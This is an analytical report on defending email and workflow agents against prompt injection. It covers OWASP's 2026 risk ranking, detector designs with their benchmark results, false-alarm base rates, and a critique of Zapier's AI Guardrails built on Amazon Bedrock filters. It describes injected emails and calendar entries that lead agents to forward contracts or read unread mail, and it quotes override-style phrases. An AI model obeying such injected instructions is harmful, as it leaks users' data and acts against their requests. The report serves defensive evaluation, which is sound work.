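OWASP published its latest list of risks on 4 August 2026. Earlier editions relied on the judgement of security practitioners. For this one, according to ReversingLabs, OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Automated classifiers sorted the 6,639 incidents that had enough detail. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

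Prompt injection ranked first in OWASP's list of LLM risks for the third time in a row. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. It stayed first partly because OWASP weighted the ranking so that one noisy year of data would not overrule practitioners' views. The weighting does not explain why practitioners worry so much about an attack that rarely appears in the incident record.

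OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", in which security teams work hard to stop injections, so few clean cases reach a public database and the count understates the risk. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) goes further, saying that low counts mean the defences are working. Low counts don't prove that, because an absence of attackers would produce the same result. The explanation also fits poorly with Copilot, whose defences failed when researchers tested them in 2025 and again in 2026. Steve Wilson, the OWASP project's co-chair, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them.

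Under-reporting is another possible explanation. Vulnerability databases list flaws in products, and most do not record attacks on the products' users. EchoLeak has an entry although it affected no customers. A company whose agent forwarded a fraudulent invoice would have no reason to file an entry, and might never learn why the agent forwarded it. Misinformation, by contrast, ranked low in the vote and high in the incident record, perhaps partly because people can notice a wrong answer without investigating its cause.

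Classification could also hide some cases. If an injected email makes an agent leak a document, someone might reasonably file the incident under sensitive information disclosure, which OWASP ranks second. It would also fit under "excessive agency", which means that a model has more tools, permissions or autonomy than it needs. That risk rose from sixth place to third. In the announcement by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity, an agent security company, calls it the risk for which expert opinion and the incident record match most clearly.

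Another possible explanation is that few criminals have tried injection so far. Google notes that attackers consider whether an attack is worthwhile, that injection long seemed exotic and difficult, and that a compromised AI system often could not carry out harmful actions reliably. The web searches give this explanation some support, because a scanner can find injections on web pages even if models' defences block them. Khodayari and colleagues found only 13 that sought confidential data, though a search for known phrases would miss subtler ones. Good defences may also discourage attackers from trying, in which case OWASP's explanation and this one are both partly right.

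Criminal interest seems to be growing. eSecurity Planet's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* cites a July 2026 report by the security company Proofpoint that criminals were developing and advertising tools for indirect injection, with some services starting at about $150 a month. An advertisement does not prove that a tool works or that anyone has bought it. But together with the campaign Sublime reported and the increase Google measured, these advertisements suggest that attackers' lack of interest may not protect email agents for much longer.

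Attackers' limited interest seems to explain what has been found on web pages better than strong defences do. Whether the same is true of email is still unknown. Finding out would require figures from a large mail provider on how many injections it finds per million messages, how many of those reach an agent, and how often the agent follows them.

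## How an injection detector reaches its verdict

Most injection detectors read the text an agent has retrieved and estimate how likely it is to contain an injection. Others test what the text does to a model, or check whether the agent's next tool call follows from the user's request. Vendors sell all three methods as injection detection, but each method fails on different messages.

### Pattern rules and small classifiers

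A pattern rule searches an email for a list of particular words or characters and returns the matches, or a count of them. In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) wrote rules that count phrases telling a model to disregard its instructions, claims of authority, names of tool actions, words about sending data out, and urgent language. They also recorded the text's length and punctuation. Rules like these run almost instantly, and an administrator can see which phrase triggered an alarm.

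However, rules don't account for meaning, so they flag harmless text, as searches by Microsoft and by Khodayari and colleagues showed. Rules also miss any wording their author did not anticipate. When Hashmi and colleagues added their rules to a simple text classifier, the results hardly changed, though the rules were more useful later as one signal among several.

A small classifier learns its patterns from labelled examples. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* describes a widely downloaded one. Its developers started with DeBERTa, a Microsoft language model that had already learned general patterns of English, and fine-tuned it on texts labelled as harmless or as injections. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its outputs better match the labels. The finished model has 184 million of these numbers, far fewer than the models that run agents.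 It computes a probability for each label and returns 0 for harmless or 1 for an injection.

The model handles only English. Protect AI's sample code cuts the input off at 512 tokens, a few hundred words, so a developer has to split a long email thread into pieces to check all of it. Each piece adds another chance of a false alarm. If every harmless piece had an independent 1 percent chance of being flagged, a harmless thread of ten pieces would have nearly a 10 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

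Protect AI tested the model on 20,000 prompts from datasets it had not used in training. It reports that the model flagged 99.74 percent of the injections (recall) and that 91.59 percent of the prompts it flagged were injections (precision). The model card does not give a false positive rate, but these figures and the overall accuracy of 95.25 percent imply that about half of the test prompts were injections and that the model flagged roughly 9 percent of the harmless ones.

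Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, traced many such false alarms to single words. Injections often contain the word "ignore", so a classifier can learn to react to the word itself. When they gave Protect AI's model a harmless question about ignoring a warning in code, it put most of its weight on "ignore" and classified the question as an injection. They built a test set, NotInject, of 339 harmless sentences containing one to three such trigger words. Four open-source classifiers, including Protect AI's and Meta's PromptGuard, each got fewer than 60 percent of these sentences right, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

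Li and Liu's own classifier, InjecGuard, is also a fine-tuned DeBERTa and is apparently an earlier version of the one now called PIGuard. They trained it on 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections, and wrote extra examples for formats that existing datasets neglected, such as emails and spreadsheets. They fed the trained model every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an injection, so any token the model flagged showed a bias. They used another model to write 1,000 harmless texts containing the flagged tokens and added these to the training data. The resulting classifier averaged more than 83 percent accuracy across harmless texts, attacks and harmless texts with trigger words.

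### A large model as judge

A developer can also describe prompt injection to a general-purpose model and ask whether a text contains an injection. Hashmi and colleagues did this with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, without giving it any training examples, and it returned a probability of attack and a short reason. A related method, PromptArmor, has a large model delete any injected instructions so that the agent can still use the rest of the text.

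*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a judge with a small classifier on AgentDojo, the test framework that CAISI used. The judge, GPT-4o, raised no false alarms on the harmless tasks, while the classifier, a fine-tuned DeBERTa model, interrupted 62 percent of them. Protect AI's figures imply a much lower rate of 9 percent, but the two rates aren't directly comparable, because an AgentDojo task can involve many tool results and a false alarm on any of them interrupts the whole task. The tool results may also differ from the prompts developers train these classifiers on.

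The judge was not much better than the classifier at catching attacks. Zhu and colleagues estimated that the judge missed at least 21 percent of injections and the classifier at least 24 percent. Both detectors stopped the agent whenever they raised an alarm, so if the agent completed a task despite an injection, the detector must have missed it. The figures are minimums because the detectors may also have missed injections in tasks the agent failed for other reasons.

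A judge takes more computing power to run, since every text needs a call to a large model. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured the average time per AgentDojo task under attack, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. PromptArmor raised it from 11 to 21 seconds, while the small classifiers added no time. The judge is also a language model that reads the attacker's words, so attackers can target it too, as in the emails that Scholten and Filar reported.

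### Thresholds and base rates

Classifiers and judges usually produce a score between 0 and 1, and someone has to set the threshold at which it raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more injections but also flags more harmless messages.

Hashmi and colleagues tested one version of their detector at two thresholds. At the lower threshold, meant for selecting messages for human review, it caught all 1,272 injections in a test set from NVIDIA but flagged 27 percent of the harmless NotInject sentences. At the higher threshold, meant for blocking actions automatically, it flagged under 2 percent of the harmless sentences but caught only 12 percent of the injections. Many harmless and malicious texts had similar scores, so no threshold could have separated them. Choosing a threshold for a large model can be even harder, because the model may give many texts exactly the same probability,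 and no threshold can separate those.

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how rare injections are. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a mailbox receives 10,000 messages, of which 5 contain injections. The detector catches 90 percent of injections and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless messages. On average it raises 4.5 true alarms (5 × 0.9) and about 100 false ones (9,995 × 0.01), so only about 4 percent of its alarms are real. The general formula is:

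share of alarms that are real = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate (the share of all messages that contain an injection, 0.0005 in the example), d is the share of injections the detector catches, and f is its false positive rate.

When attacks are this rare, nearly all the errors come from harmless mail, so catching more attacks barely increases the share of alarms that are real. A detector that caught all five injections would still raise about 100 false alarms, and just under 5 percent of its alarms would be real. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1 percent instead would leave about 10 false alarms, and about 31 percent of alarms would be real.

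The formula also shows why precision measured in the laboratory is a poor guide to precision on real email. Protect AI's 92 percent came from a test in which about half the prompts were injections. If the same model made errors at the same rates on the 10,000 messages, it would catch all five injections but also flag about 930 harmless messages, so fewer than 1 percent of its alarms would be real. Nobody has published the true base rate for email, but if it is below 5 in 10,000, an even smaller share of the alarms would be real.

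The harm from a false alarm depends on what the software does next. A warning label on 100 harmless messages is a nuisance. If the software instead withholds those messages from the agent, the user may get a summary of the week's mail that omits them, with no sign that anything is missing.

### Testing whether the text diverts a model

A detector can also give a model a trivial task and check whether the text being screened disrupts it. In known-answer detection, the software tells a separate model to repeat a secret key, which is a short string, and to ignore whatever follows. It then adds the email. If the reply does not contain the key, the software flags the email as having diverted the model. The software picks the key at random, so the attacker cannot simply supply the right answer.

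An ordinary model is poorly suited to this job. If it ignores an injection, it repeats the key and the detector misses the attack. It also sometimes fails to repeat the key after reading harmless text, which causes a false alarm. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) therefore fine-tunes the testing model to be easier to divert. The model has no tools and no access to the user's accounts, so diverting it does no direct harm.

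The testing model's training alternates between an attacker's step and a defender's step. In the attacker's step, a program searches for injections that hijack the application's own model but still leave the secret key in the testing model's reply. In the defender's step, training adjusts the testing model to omit the key when it reads those injections and repeat it when it reads clean text. This is called a minimax problem because the defender minimises its errors against an attacker trying to maximise them.

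Liu and colleagues tested DataSentinel on seven language tasks, including spam detection, grammar correction and summarisation. It flagged almost no clean text and missed at most 7 percent of injections from any of nine existing attacks. Known-answer detection with an ordinary model wrongly flagged up to 10 percent of clean texts and missed up to 21 percent of injections from attacks that a program had optimised. DataSentinel was less effective when the attacker wanted the application to perform its usual task but give the wrong answer, for example to let a spam message through a spam filter. Such a text may contain no new instruction to divert the testing model.

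MELON applies the same idea to the agent itself. Each time the agent proposes a tool call, the software runs the model a second time with the same retrieved text, but replaces the user's request with a neutral task, such as summarising the text and carrying out any instructions in it. If both runs produce much the same tool call, the call probably came from the retrieved text, so the software stops the agent. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the morning's mail and the agent proposes forwarding a contract to a stranger. If the second run also proposes forwarding the contract, the user's request was not the reason for it.

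The software describes each tool call in words, converts the description to an embedding, and raises an alarm if the similarity between embeddings from the two runs exceeds 0.8. It keeps every call from the second run for comparison, because the normal run may do the user's work first and reach the attacker's task several steps later. In the team's test with GPT-4o, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 left the attack success rate at about 1 percent. Comparing the model's whole response instead of just the tool calls raised that rate to 17 percent, because the accompanying text differed between runs even when the calls were the same.

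MELON interrupted 9 percent of harmless tasks. Zhu and colleagues consider these alarms justified, saying that in every case the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page. Following such instructions is risky, but people do ask assistants to deal with the requests in their inbox, and they would consider such an alarm an error.

Of 66 attacks that MELON missed, 73 percent needed only a misleading answer, so there was no tool call to compare. The phishing emails that Barracuda reported would belong to this group.

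Zhu and colleagues call their defence provable because they derived an upper limit on its error rate. The limit applies to a version that averages the results of many different neutral tasks, and it shrinks exponentially as the number of tasks grows. But the inequality behind it requires the runs to err independently. Runs of the same model on the same email are likely to share some mistakes, so the real error rate could be much higher than the limit.

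### Tracing a tool call to its cause

Three defences published in 2026 detect injections by trying to determine whether the agent proposed a tool call because of the user's request or because of something it retrieved. Their developers hope this will catch injections with unfamiliar wording, since an injection has to influence the agent to succeed, however the attacker phrases it.

Before a tool call runs, AttriGuard leaves the user's request unchanged and has a language model rewrite the retrieved text, keeping its facts but making it less likely to work as a command. The model turns code-like structures into ordinary sentences and direct address into third-person statements, so "You should send the report" becomes a statement that, according to the text, the report should be sent. A stricter setting also weakens any reasons the text gives for acting. The agent then chooses its next step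 again using the rewritten text. If the agent no longer proposes the tool call, AttriGuard blocks it.

To keep the comparison fair, He and colleagues hold the agent's earlier actions the same as in the real run, because two independent runs would diverge for harmless reasons. The software first looks in the second run for a call to the same function with the same details. If only the function matches, another model decides whether the original call fits the user's request. The real run still uses the original text, since rewriting can lose details the agent needs. An agent working only from the rewritten text completed 62 percent of harmless tasks, compared with 71 percent under the full method.

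CausalArmor measures influence with probabilities. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, run the check only when the agent proposes an action with serious consequences, such as sending or writing something. The software removes the user's request from the model's input and computes how much less likely the action becomes. It then puts the request back and does the same for each piece of retrieved text. The influence of a piece X is:

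influence of X = log P(action, given everything) − log P(action, given everything except X)

Suppose an agent that has read a stranger's email has a 0.6 probability of forwarding a contract. Without the user's request, the probability would be 0.5, and without the email, it would be 0.001. The influence of the request is log(0.6 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.2, and that of the email is log(0.6 ÷ 0.001), or about 6.4. Because the email has much more influence, the software cleans it and has the agent choose again. The software also hides the agent's reasoning after that email, because that reasoning might lead the agent back to the same action.

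An adjustable margin serves as the threshold. At zero, the software cleans a piece of text only if its influence exceeds that of the user's request. Raising the margin makes it clean less influential text too, until it cleans everything. Providers of commercial models often do not disclose the probabilities that the formula needs, so Kim and colleagues calculate them with a smaller open model, Gemma 3 12B, and assume that the same pieces of text would influence both models. In their tests, small models with at least 12 billion parameters worked well as substitutes for the agent's own model. They also prove that the risk of a harmful action is exponentially small, but the proof assumes that the cleaning works. They advise against using CausalArmor on its own.

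AgentSentry combines the two kinds of change. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, pause the agent each time a tool returns text and compare its next step under four conditions:

| | Text as retrieved | Text with suspected instructions removed |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | The agent's normal run | Does the proposed action survive? |
| Neutral probe in place of the request | What does the text try to make the agent do? | Does that attempt disappear? |

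The software raises an alarm if removing the suspected instructions makes the agent drop its proposed action and also makes the attempt found by the probe disappear. It also looks for a gradual shift over three successive tool results, and for actions that an earlier probe predicted. After an alarm, the agent continues from the cleaned text.

One of the team's examples shows why the timing matters. A user asked an agent to arrange a lunch, and the calendar contained an injected instruction to read and forward the user's unread mail. The agent first looked up a contact and then proposed the lunch event. The software allowed both steps because the agent would have taken them without the injected instruction. The agent next proposed reading the unread mail. The software blocked this step because the agent no longer proposed it once the calendar text had been cleaned. A detector that stopped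 the agent as soon as it found the injection would also have stopped it from arranging the lunch.

He and colleagues compared detectors of most of these types on AgentDojo. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, and averaged over four fixed kinds of attack, they found:

| Defence | How it works | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 16.9% | 57.6% |
| PromptGuard | Small classifier | 9.6% | 40.2% |
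| PIGuard | Small classifier | 0.9% | 34.8% |
| PromptArmor | Large model | 0.5% | 54.4% |
| DataSentinel | Secret key | 14.0% | 51.1% |
| MELON | Second run without the request | 0.3% | 54.4% |
| AttriGuard | Second run with weakened text | 0.0% | 67.4% |

PIGuard stopped most attacks, but the agent completed far fewer harmless tasks. DataSentinel missed very few injections in its developers' tests, which used short language tasks, but it stopped hardly any attacks in AgentDojo, where the injections are in the output of tools. AttriGuard's advantage is less general than the table suggests. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, it still blocked every attack, but the agent completed 54 percent of harmless tasks, down from 60 percent without a defence. These attacks came from a fixed list, and every defence that the team tested further did worse against attackers who adapted to it.

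The team had also removed 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases because they fell outside the method's aims. These included attacks that succeed if the agent merely gives a misleading answer, and tasks in which the user tells the agent to do whatever a file says. In those tasks, the cause of a tool call no longer shows whether the call is legitimate, because the user has asked the agent to follow the file.

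AttriGuard and CausalArmor both did worse in a rival team's tests than in their developers' own. Kim and colleagues reported an average attack success rate of 0.3 percent for CausalArmor, with little effect on harmless tasks. Zhang and colleagues measured 12 to 13 percent, depending on the agent's model, and found that CausalArmor interfered with 45 to 66 percent of harmless tasks. They also found success rates of 1.5 to 7.3 percent and false positive rates of 21 to 26 percent for AttriGuard. The teams used different models and attacks, and a team publishing a new method has less reason to tune competing methods carefully. Still, the gaps are large enough that a developer's own figures should count as a best case.

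None of 949 attacks succeeded against any of the three models on which AgentSentry's developers tested it. This suggests a true success rate below about 0.4 percent for similar attacks, but not for other kinds. When the developers designed longer tasks, in which an injection acted only after many steps or through the agent's memory, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded. AgentSentry also interfered with 2 to 5 percent of the harmless tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark. At 20 tasks a day, that would mean an unnecessary intervention every one to three days. The checks increased the average time for a harmless task from 17 to 38 seconds.

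### Detection along an email's attack chain

A detector that labels each email as harmless or malicious treats a failed injection and a successful one alike. In September 2026, Hashmi and colleagues proposed a detector for email agents that estimates how far an injection would get. They divided a fully successful attack into stages: the agent retrieves the email, the email gets past the defences, the agent calls a tool, and the call has the destination and content that the attacker wanted.

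The data came from LLMail-Inject, a public Microsoft challenge in which entrants wrote emails to hijack a simulated assistant. The defences caught about half of the roughly 460,000 entries after retrieval. A further 47 percent got past the defences but did not lead to a tool call, and only 0.7 percent succeeded completely. A detector that labelled every entry a failure would therefore be more than 99 percent accurate, so the team mainly used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall (2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)) and is high only if both are high.

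The detector itself is simple enough to run on an ordinary computer:

- A text classifier weighs the words, word pairs and character sequences in an email, giving less weight to those that are common everywhere.
- Separate classifiers estimate whether the email would complete each stage.
- Pattern rules look for suspicious phrases.
- Consistency checks compare the email with the user's request, for example to see whether it asks the agent to send something when the user asked only for a summary.

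A final formula multiplies each of these signals by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total to a risk score between 0 and 1.

The team first tested how well simple classifiers could predict each stage. When they mixed the challenge's two phases and split the entries at random, the F1 score for predicting tool calls was 0.53. When they trained on the first phase and tested on the second, it fell to 0.08. The score for predicting full success fell from 0.17 to zero. A random split puts similar emails from the same period in both training and test data, an advantage a detector won't have against future attacks.

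The later stages seemed easier to predict. Once the agent had called a tool, a classifier achieved an F1 score of 0.94, even across phases, at predicting whether the call had the attacker's intended destination. Hashmi and colleagues conclude that defenders should check a tool call's details separately from the email's text. That is sensible advice, but the F1 score is weak support for it, because a classifier that always predicts success will score well if most calls have the intended destination. The classifier's AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, was only 0.63, and guessing would give 0.5.

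The main comparison used five collections of attacks and harmless texts. At the strict threshold, the complete detector had an average F1 score of 0.41, compared with 0.22 for Protect AI's, the best of five existing classifiers. Without the consistency checks, its average fell to 0.35. But the team had trained the new detector on other examples from some of the same collections, and did not modify the existing classifiers. The new detector scored 0.73 on BIPIA, one of the collections it had trained on, where Protect AI's scored zero, but it caught only 2 percent of NVIDIA's injections, which were new to it.

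GPT-4.1 mini did better overall without any training. It caught 75 percent of NVIDIA's injections, flagged a similar share of the harmless NotInject sentences, and had a higher average F1 score. But the new detector beat it on BIPIA and doesn't need to call an outside model for each email. A company that cannot send its mail to another provider might choose it for that reason alone.

Training on harmless texts that resemble attacks had one of the largest effects in the study. A text classifier trained on LLMail-Inject and BIPIA alone flagged 65 percent of the harmless sentences in NotInject. When the team added some of these sentences to the training data, the classifier flagged 0.6 percent of the rest, and its F1 score on BIPIA fell only from 0.77 to 0.73.

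The study provides little evidence about how the detector handles ordinary mail, though. The team did not run it inside a working email agent. The LLMail-Inject test included only 203 harmless emails, and BIPIA has 1,200 harmless texts against 175,000 attacks. The strict threshold is based on NotInject, a set of 339 sentences that another language model wrote to be confusing. The detector wrongly flagged seven of them, or 2 percent, but its rate on real invoices, newsletters and meeting notes could be higher or lower.

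The test was too small to show whether the detector was good enough for a real mailbox. Even with no false alarms on 339 texts, the true false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 0.9 percent. In the earlier example, only 4 percent of alarms were real at a false positive rate of 1 percent, compared with 31 percent at a rate of 0.1 percent. To show with reasonable confidence that a detector's false positive rate is below 0.1 percent, a developer would need to run it on about 3,000 ordinary emails without a false alarm.

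## What Zapier's injection detection does and what Zapier claims for it

Zapier's software links other companies' applications so that an event in one starts an action in another. For example, a customer can have each new supplier email added to a spreadsheet without writing code. Some of these workflows now include a language model that reads text from outside and may be able to act on it. On 30 March 2026 Zapier announced AI Guardrails by Zapier, a set of checks that customers can add to such workflows. One checks for prompt injection, and the others check for personal data, toxic language or emotional tone.

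### What the check does

The injection check takes text and returns a detection status and a recommended action, according to Zapier's list of the product's actions. The list includes confidence scores for toxicity and tone but not for prompt attacks, so a customer apparently can't tell whether a flagged email was a borderline case.

Zapier runs the check with a large language model through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted AI models. It uses simpler machine learning to detect personal data and emotional tone. In *AI Guardrails*, Zapier's guide to the feature, Spector (2026) explains that a pattern-based classifier suits well-defined categories, while a large model is better at catching an injection "buried in otherwise normal-looking text". That is plausible, but the advantage may be smaller than this suggests. When Zhu and colleagues compared a large model with a small classifier,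 the large model raised far fewer false alarms but missed nearly as many injections.

Zapier's integration page shows two fields for customers to fill in: the text to check, and whether to raise an error if the check detects an attack. If the error setting is on, a detection stops the workflow. Otherwise the workflow continues, and the customer has to add another step, such as a filter, to act on the result. Zapier's announcement calls the feature "Prompt Injection Blocking", but it blocks a detected attack only if the customer has set up the workflow to stop.

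If the alarm is false, stopping the workflow also leaves a genuine invoice unprocessed until someone notices. A customer who expects false alarms can send flagged emails to a colleague for review instead.

The check covers only the text the customer gives it. Someone screening calendar invitations might submit the description but forget the title, where Nassi and colleagues put the instructions in their attacks on Gemini. Miggo put its instructions in the description, so a customer would need to submit both.

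### Before or after the model

A Zap is a fixed workflow in Zapier. It starts with a trigger, such as a new email, and then runs a series of steps that the customer has chosen. An AI Guardrails check included as a step runs every time the workflow reaches it.

Zapier gives conflicting advice on where in a Zap to put injection detection. In the announcement, it describes the product as reviewing "user or external input before it reaches an AI model". But it also says the product checks text that a model has already generated, and that customers add the step "after any AI action". The setup guide has the same conflict. Its instructions put the check after the AI step, while its list of uses recommends checking outside input for injections before passing it to a model.

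This is probably because Zapier wrote one set of instructions for several different checks. A check for personal data or toxic language in a model's drafted reply has to come after the model, but a check for injections should run on what the stranger wrote. A customer who follows the general instructions for the injection check would therefore check the wrong text.

A Zap might use a model to summarise each new email, then post the summary to a team's chat channel. If the check comes before the model and the error setting is on, a flagged email never reaches the model. If the check comes after the model, the check reads only the summary. If the model had followed an instruction in the email to describe a fake invoice as urgent, the summary would say that an urgent invoice had arrived, which doesn't look like an attack.

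A check after the model can still be useful. If the model copies the injected instructions into its summary, the check could stop them from reaching another model later in the workflow. But if the AI step has its own tools, it may have sent a message or changed a record before the check runs.

Spector's example correctly runs injection detection before the AI step. Someone submits a web form, AI Guardrails checks the submission, and ChatGPT summarises it only if the check finds nothing. In *How to build safe and trustworthy AI agents with Zapier*, which Zapier updated in August, Akkawi (2026) writes that customers can screen content before or after an AI step that uses tools. Akkawi calls injection screening a "baseline safeguard" whenever such a step processes outside content.

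### When the agent has to call the check itself

In Zapier Agents, a model decides which steps to take. A customer can add AI Guardrails to the agent's tools and state in the agent's prompt when to use it. Zapier says the agent will then run the check "when its instructions call for it".

Zapier's documentation implies that this arrangement is much weaker than a fixed step, although Zapier does not say so and no public test seems to have measured the difference. The check runs only if the model calls it. The model will probably do so most of the time, but an injection is meant to make the model depart from its instructions, including the instruction to run the check.

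The model has usually also read the text before it is checked. To request a check, the model has to produce a tool call containing the text, so the text must already be in its context window. Suppose a customer tells a mail agent to check every message before acting on it. The agent searches the mailbox and gets back twelve messages, one of them malicious. All twelve are now in its context window, unchecked. If the malicious message gets the agent to forward a document immediately, the check never runs.

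If the check runs and detects the attack, the result goes back to the same model, which still has the malicious message in its context. The warning may well make the model less likely to follow the message's instructions, but what happens next still depends on how the model responds. Zapier's setup guide does not explain whether the error setting, which halts a Zap, would also halt an agent.

The third option is to put the check on an MCP server, which makes it available to AI applications such as Claude or the programming tool Cursor. Here too, the model decides whether to call the check. If the application reads email through another company's connector, the text does not pass through Zapier unless the model sends it there.

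AI Guardrails is free on all plans, according to Spector, but Zapier charges two "tasks", its billing unit, for each MCP tool call, so checking twelve emails one at a time would use 24 tasks. Customers could save tasks by checking several emails in one call, but a positive result might then not show which email caused it.

### The move from Agents to AI by Zapier

Since the announcement, Zapier has started moving Agents into ordinary Zaps. Collab365 Spaces' *Zapier folds standalone Agents into normal Zaps* dates the general release of the necessary features to 15 July 2026. Zapier converts each agent into a Zap with a trigger and a single AI by Zapier step, which holds the agent's prompt and all its tools. It has not set a date for turning off the standalone Agents product.

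The conversion does not improve the placement of the injection check. An agent's tools stay inside the AI step, so AI Guardrails presumably remains a tool that the model may or may not call. In its instructions for the new step, Zapier says the model decides "when and how many times to call each tool".

Customers can now fix this themselves by adding the check as a separate step between the trigger and the AI step, so that it runs every time, whatever the model does. This is a clear improvement for a Zap that starts when an email arrives, because the check scans the email before the model processes it.

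A separate check before the AI step does not cover text that the model looks up during that step. If the new email mentions a contract and the model searches the mailbox or a shared folder for it, the results arrive after the check has finished. A malicious document in that folder would reach the model unchecked unless the model itself ran a check on it. The more freedom a customer gives the AI step to look things up, the smaller the share of its input that the first check covers.

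Customers can also require approval for a particular tool, which pauses the Zap until someone reviews the proposed action. This safeguard doesn't depend on how the model behaves, but Zapier leaves it off by default.

### The complaint about web search

Zapier was already using some form of injection detection before it released AI Guardrails. The public evidence for this is an exchange on its customer forum. In December 2025 a customer, doordesk.ai (2025), complained in *Security risks of using Web Search in Zapier's Agent builder* that every agent came with a web search tool that customers could not turn off. The customer argued that telling the agent in its prompt not to search was not enough, because an agent misled by an injection could still use the tool to send private information to an attacker.

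A Zapier community manager replied four days later, quoting the company's support team. The team said Zapier already had guardrails that "detect prompt injection attempts in agent inputs" and stop the agent from running when they find one. It had also filed a request for a way to turn off web search, but for the moment web search had to stay on.

Unlike AI Guardrails, the protection described in this reply seems to have run automatically on every agent. The reply does not define "input". If the term covers only the message that starts the agent, the protection would miss the danger the customer described, because a malicious web page reaches the agent later, as a search result. If it covers everything the agent reads, the protection would be better placed than AI Guardrails, which Zapier announced four months later. The reply also does not indicate how many attacks the detection caught.

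It is also unclear whether AI by Zapier has the same automatic detection. Akkawi recommends that customers add screening themselves and mentions no built-in screening, so they would be unwise to count on it.

Zapier has since met the customer's specific request, at least in the new product. In AI by Zapier, web browsing is an option that customers switch on. Leaving it off removes a source of malicious text and a possible way for data to get out. A customer who does not need web search gains more from leaving it off than from a detector, because doing so works even against injections that no detector would recognise.

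### Amazon's filter underneath

Zapier did not build the filter behind its injection check. According to its setup guide, the filter comes from Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a product of Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS. In AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, prompt attacks are "user prompts" meant to get past a model's safety training, override the developer's instructions or extract confidential information. AWS divides them into three types:

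- Jailbreaks try to make the model produce harmful content that its training taught it to refuse.
- Prompt injections try to override what the developer told the model to do. In AWS's example, the user of a banking assistant tells it to ignore everything earlier and explain, as a chef, how to bake a pizza.
- Prompt leakage attacks try to make the model reveal the developer's instructions.

All three definitions concern what a user types, so AWS's "prompt injection" means direct injection, whereas the main danger for a connected agent is indirect injection. The filter may still catch many indirect injections, because it checks text regardless of who wrote it, and an email that tells a model to ignore its instructions reads much like a user's prompt that does the same.

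An email that asks the agent to forward an invoice to the accounts department is harder to fit into AWS's definition. It does not ask for harmful content or the developer's instructions, and it does not clearly override anything, since the developer may have built the agent to forward invoices. The fraudulent emails that Sublime reported in October 2026 made almost the same request, although they also contained hidden text that might have exposed them.

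Developers who use Bedrock directly can set the filter's strength (none, low, medium or high) and choose whether it blocks attacks or only reports them. A higher strength presumably involves the same trade-off as a lower threshold.

They also choose between two tiers. According to AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*, the Classic tier supports English, French and Spanish, while the Standard tier supports many more languages. Only the Standard tier detects prompt leakage, and it also handles text containing code better. AWS describes it as "more robust" against prompt attacks but gives no figures for either tier.

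In some cases, developers also have to mark the text they want checked. A model's input usually contains both the developer's instructions and the user's text, which can look alike. For example, a developer might write "You are a banking assistant", and an attacker might write "You are a chemistry expert". Developers put tags around the user's text so that the filter checks only that part and doesn't flag their own instructions.

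For two of Bedrock's operations, InvokeModel and its streaming version, AWS checks the input for prompt attacks only if the developer includes these tags. A developer could therefore turn the filter on, set it to high and still have no protection from it. Testing would not reveal the problem unless it included a known attack, because the result would look the same as when the filter finds nothing suspicious.

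Zapier's customers put text in a field and do not have to deal with tags. But Zapier has not disclosed which filter strength or tier it uses, which Bedrock operation it calls, how it marks the text or which model it uses. It describes Amazon's filter as "configurable", but the action has no settings for customers to change. Zapier also does not say whether the status customers receive is the filter's verdict alone or whether another model contributes to it.

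If Zapier uses the Classic tier, a company that receives its email in German is relying on a filter that does not support German. Zapier says only that support for other languages may vary. Spector adds that coverage and accuracy may change as Amazon's services and models change, and recommends that customers test the checks on their own content before they publish a workflow. A company that tested the check in April could therefore get different results in October without changing anything.

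### Zapier's stated limits

Zapier claims more for AI Guardrails in its marketing than in its setup guide. In the announcement, Brandon Sammut, its chief people and AI transformation officer, said the product gives teams "an actual enforcement layer". Zapier also called it a unique capability among automation products. In the setup guide, Zapier says the product should supplement customers' existing security measures, not replace them, and that no AI detection system is completely accurate.

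The guide warns that the checks may miss injections and jailbreaks, and lists unusual formatting, ambiguous language and new attack techniques among the causes. They may also flag harmless text. Zapier advises customers to have a person review sensitive workflows, add other checks on input and output, and periodically audit the product's accuracy. Akkawi also recommends limiting the agent's permissions, so that an injection the checks miss can do little damage.

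Sammut's description is reasonable for a Zap in which the check comes before the model and the error setting is on. The software then stops every email the check flags, whatever the model would have done with it. If the check runs only when an agent calls it, "enforcement" is too strong a word, because nothing forces the agent to call it.

### What Zapier keeps

Zapier has published two different accounts of how long it stores the data that AI Guardrails checks, which can include private email. In a product notice, Zapier says that AI Guardrails "does not retain any data" and that it does not store content after the action completes. In the setup guide, Zapier says that this data stays in its logs for 7 days and in the customer's record of Zap runs for 29 to 69 days.

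Both statements could be true if the notice covers only the check itself and the guide covers the Zapier platform around it. A customer deciding whether to send confidential messages through the check is safer assuming that the guide's longer periods apply. Customers can delete their Zap run records sooner, and those on the Enterprise plan can shorten the storage period to as little as 7 days. Zapier also says neither it nor Amazon uses the text to train or improve models.

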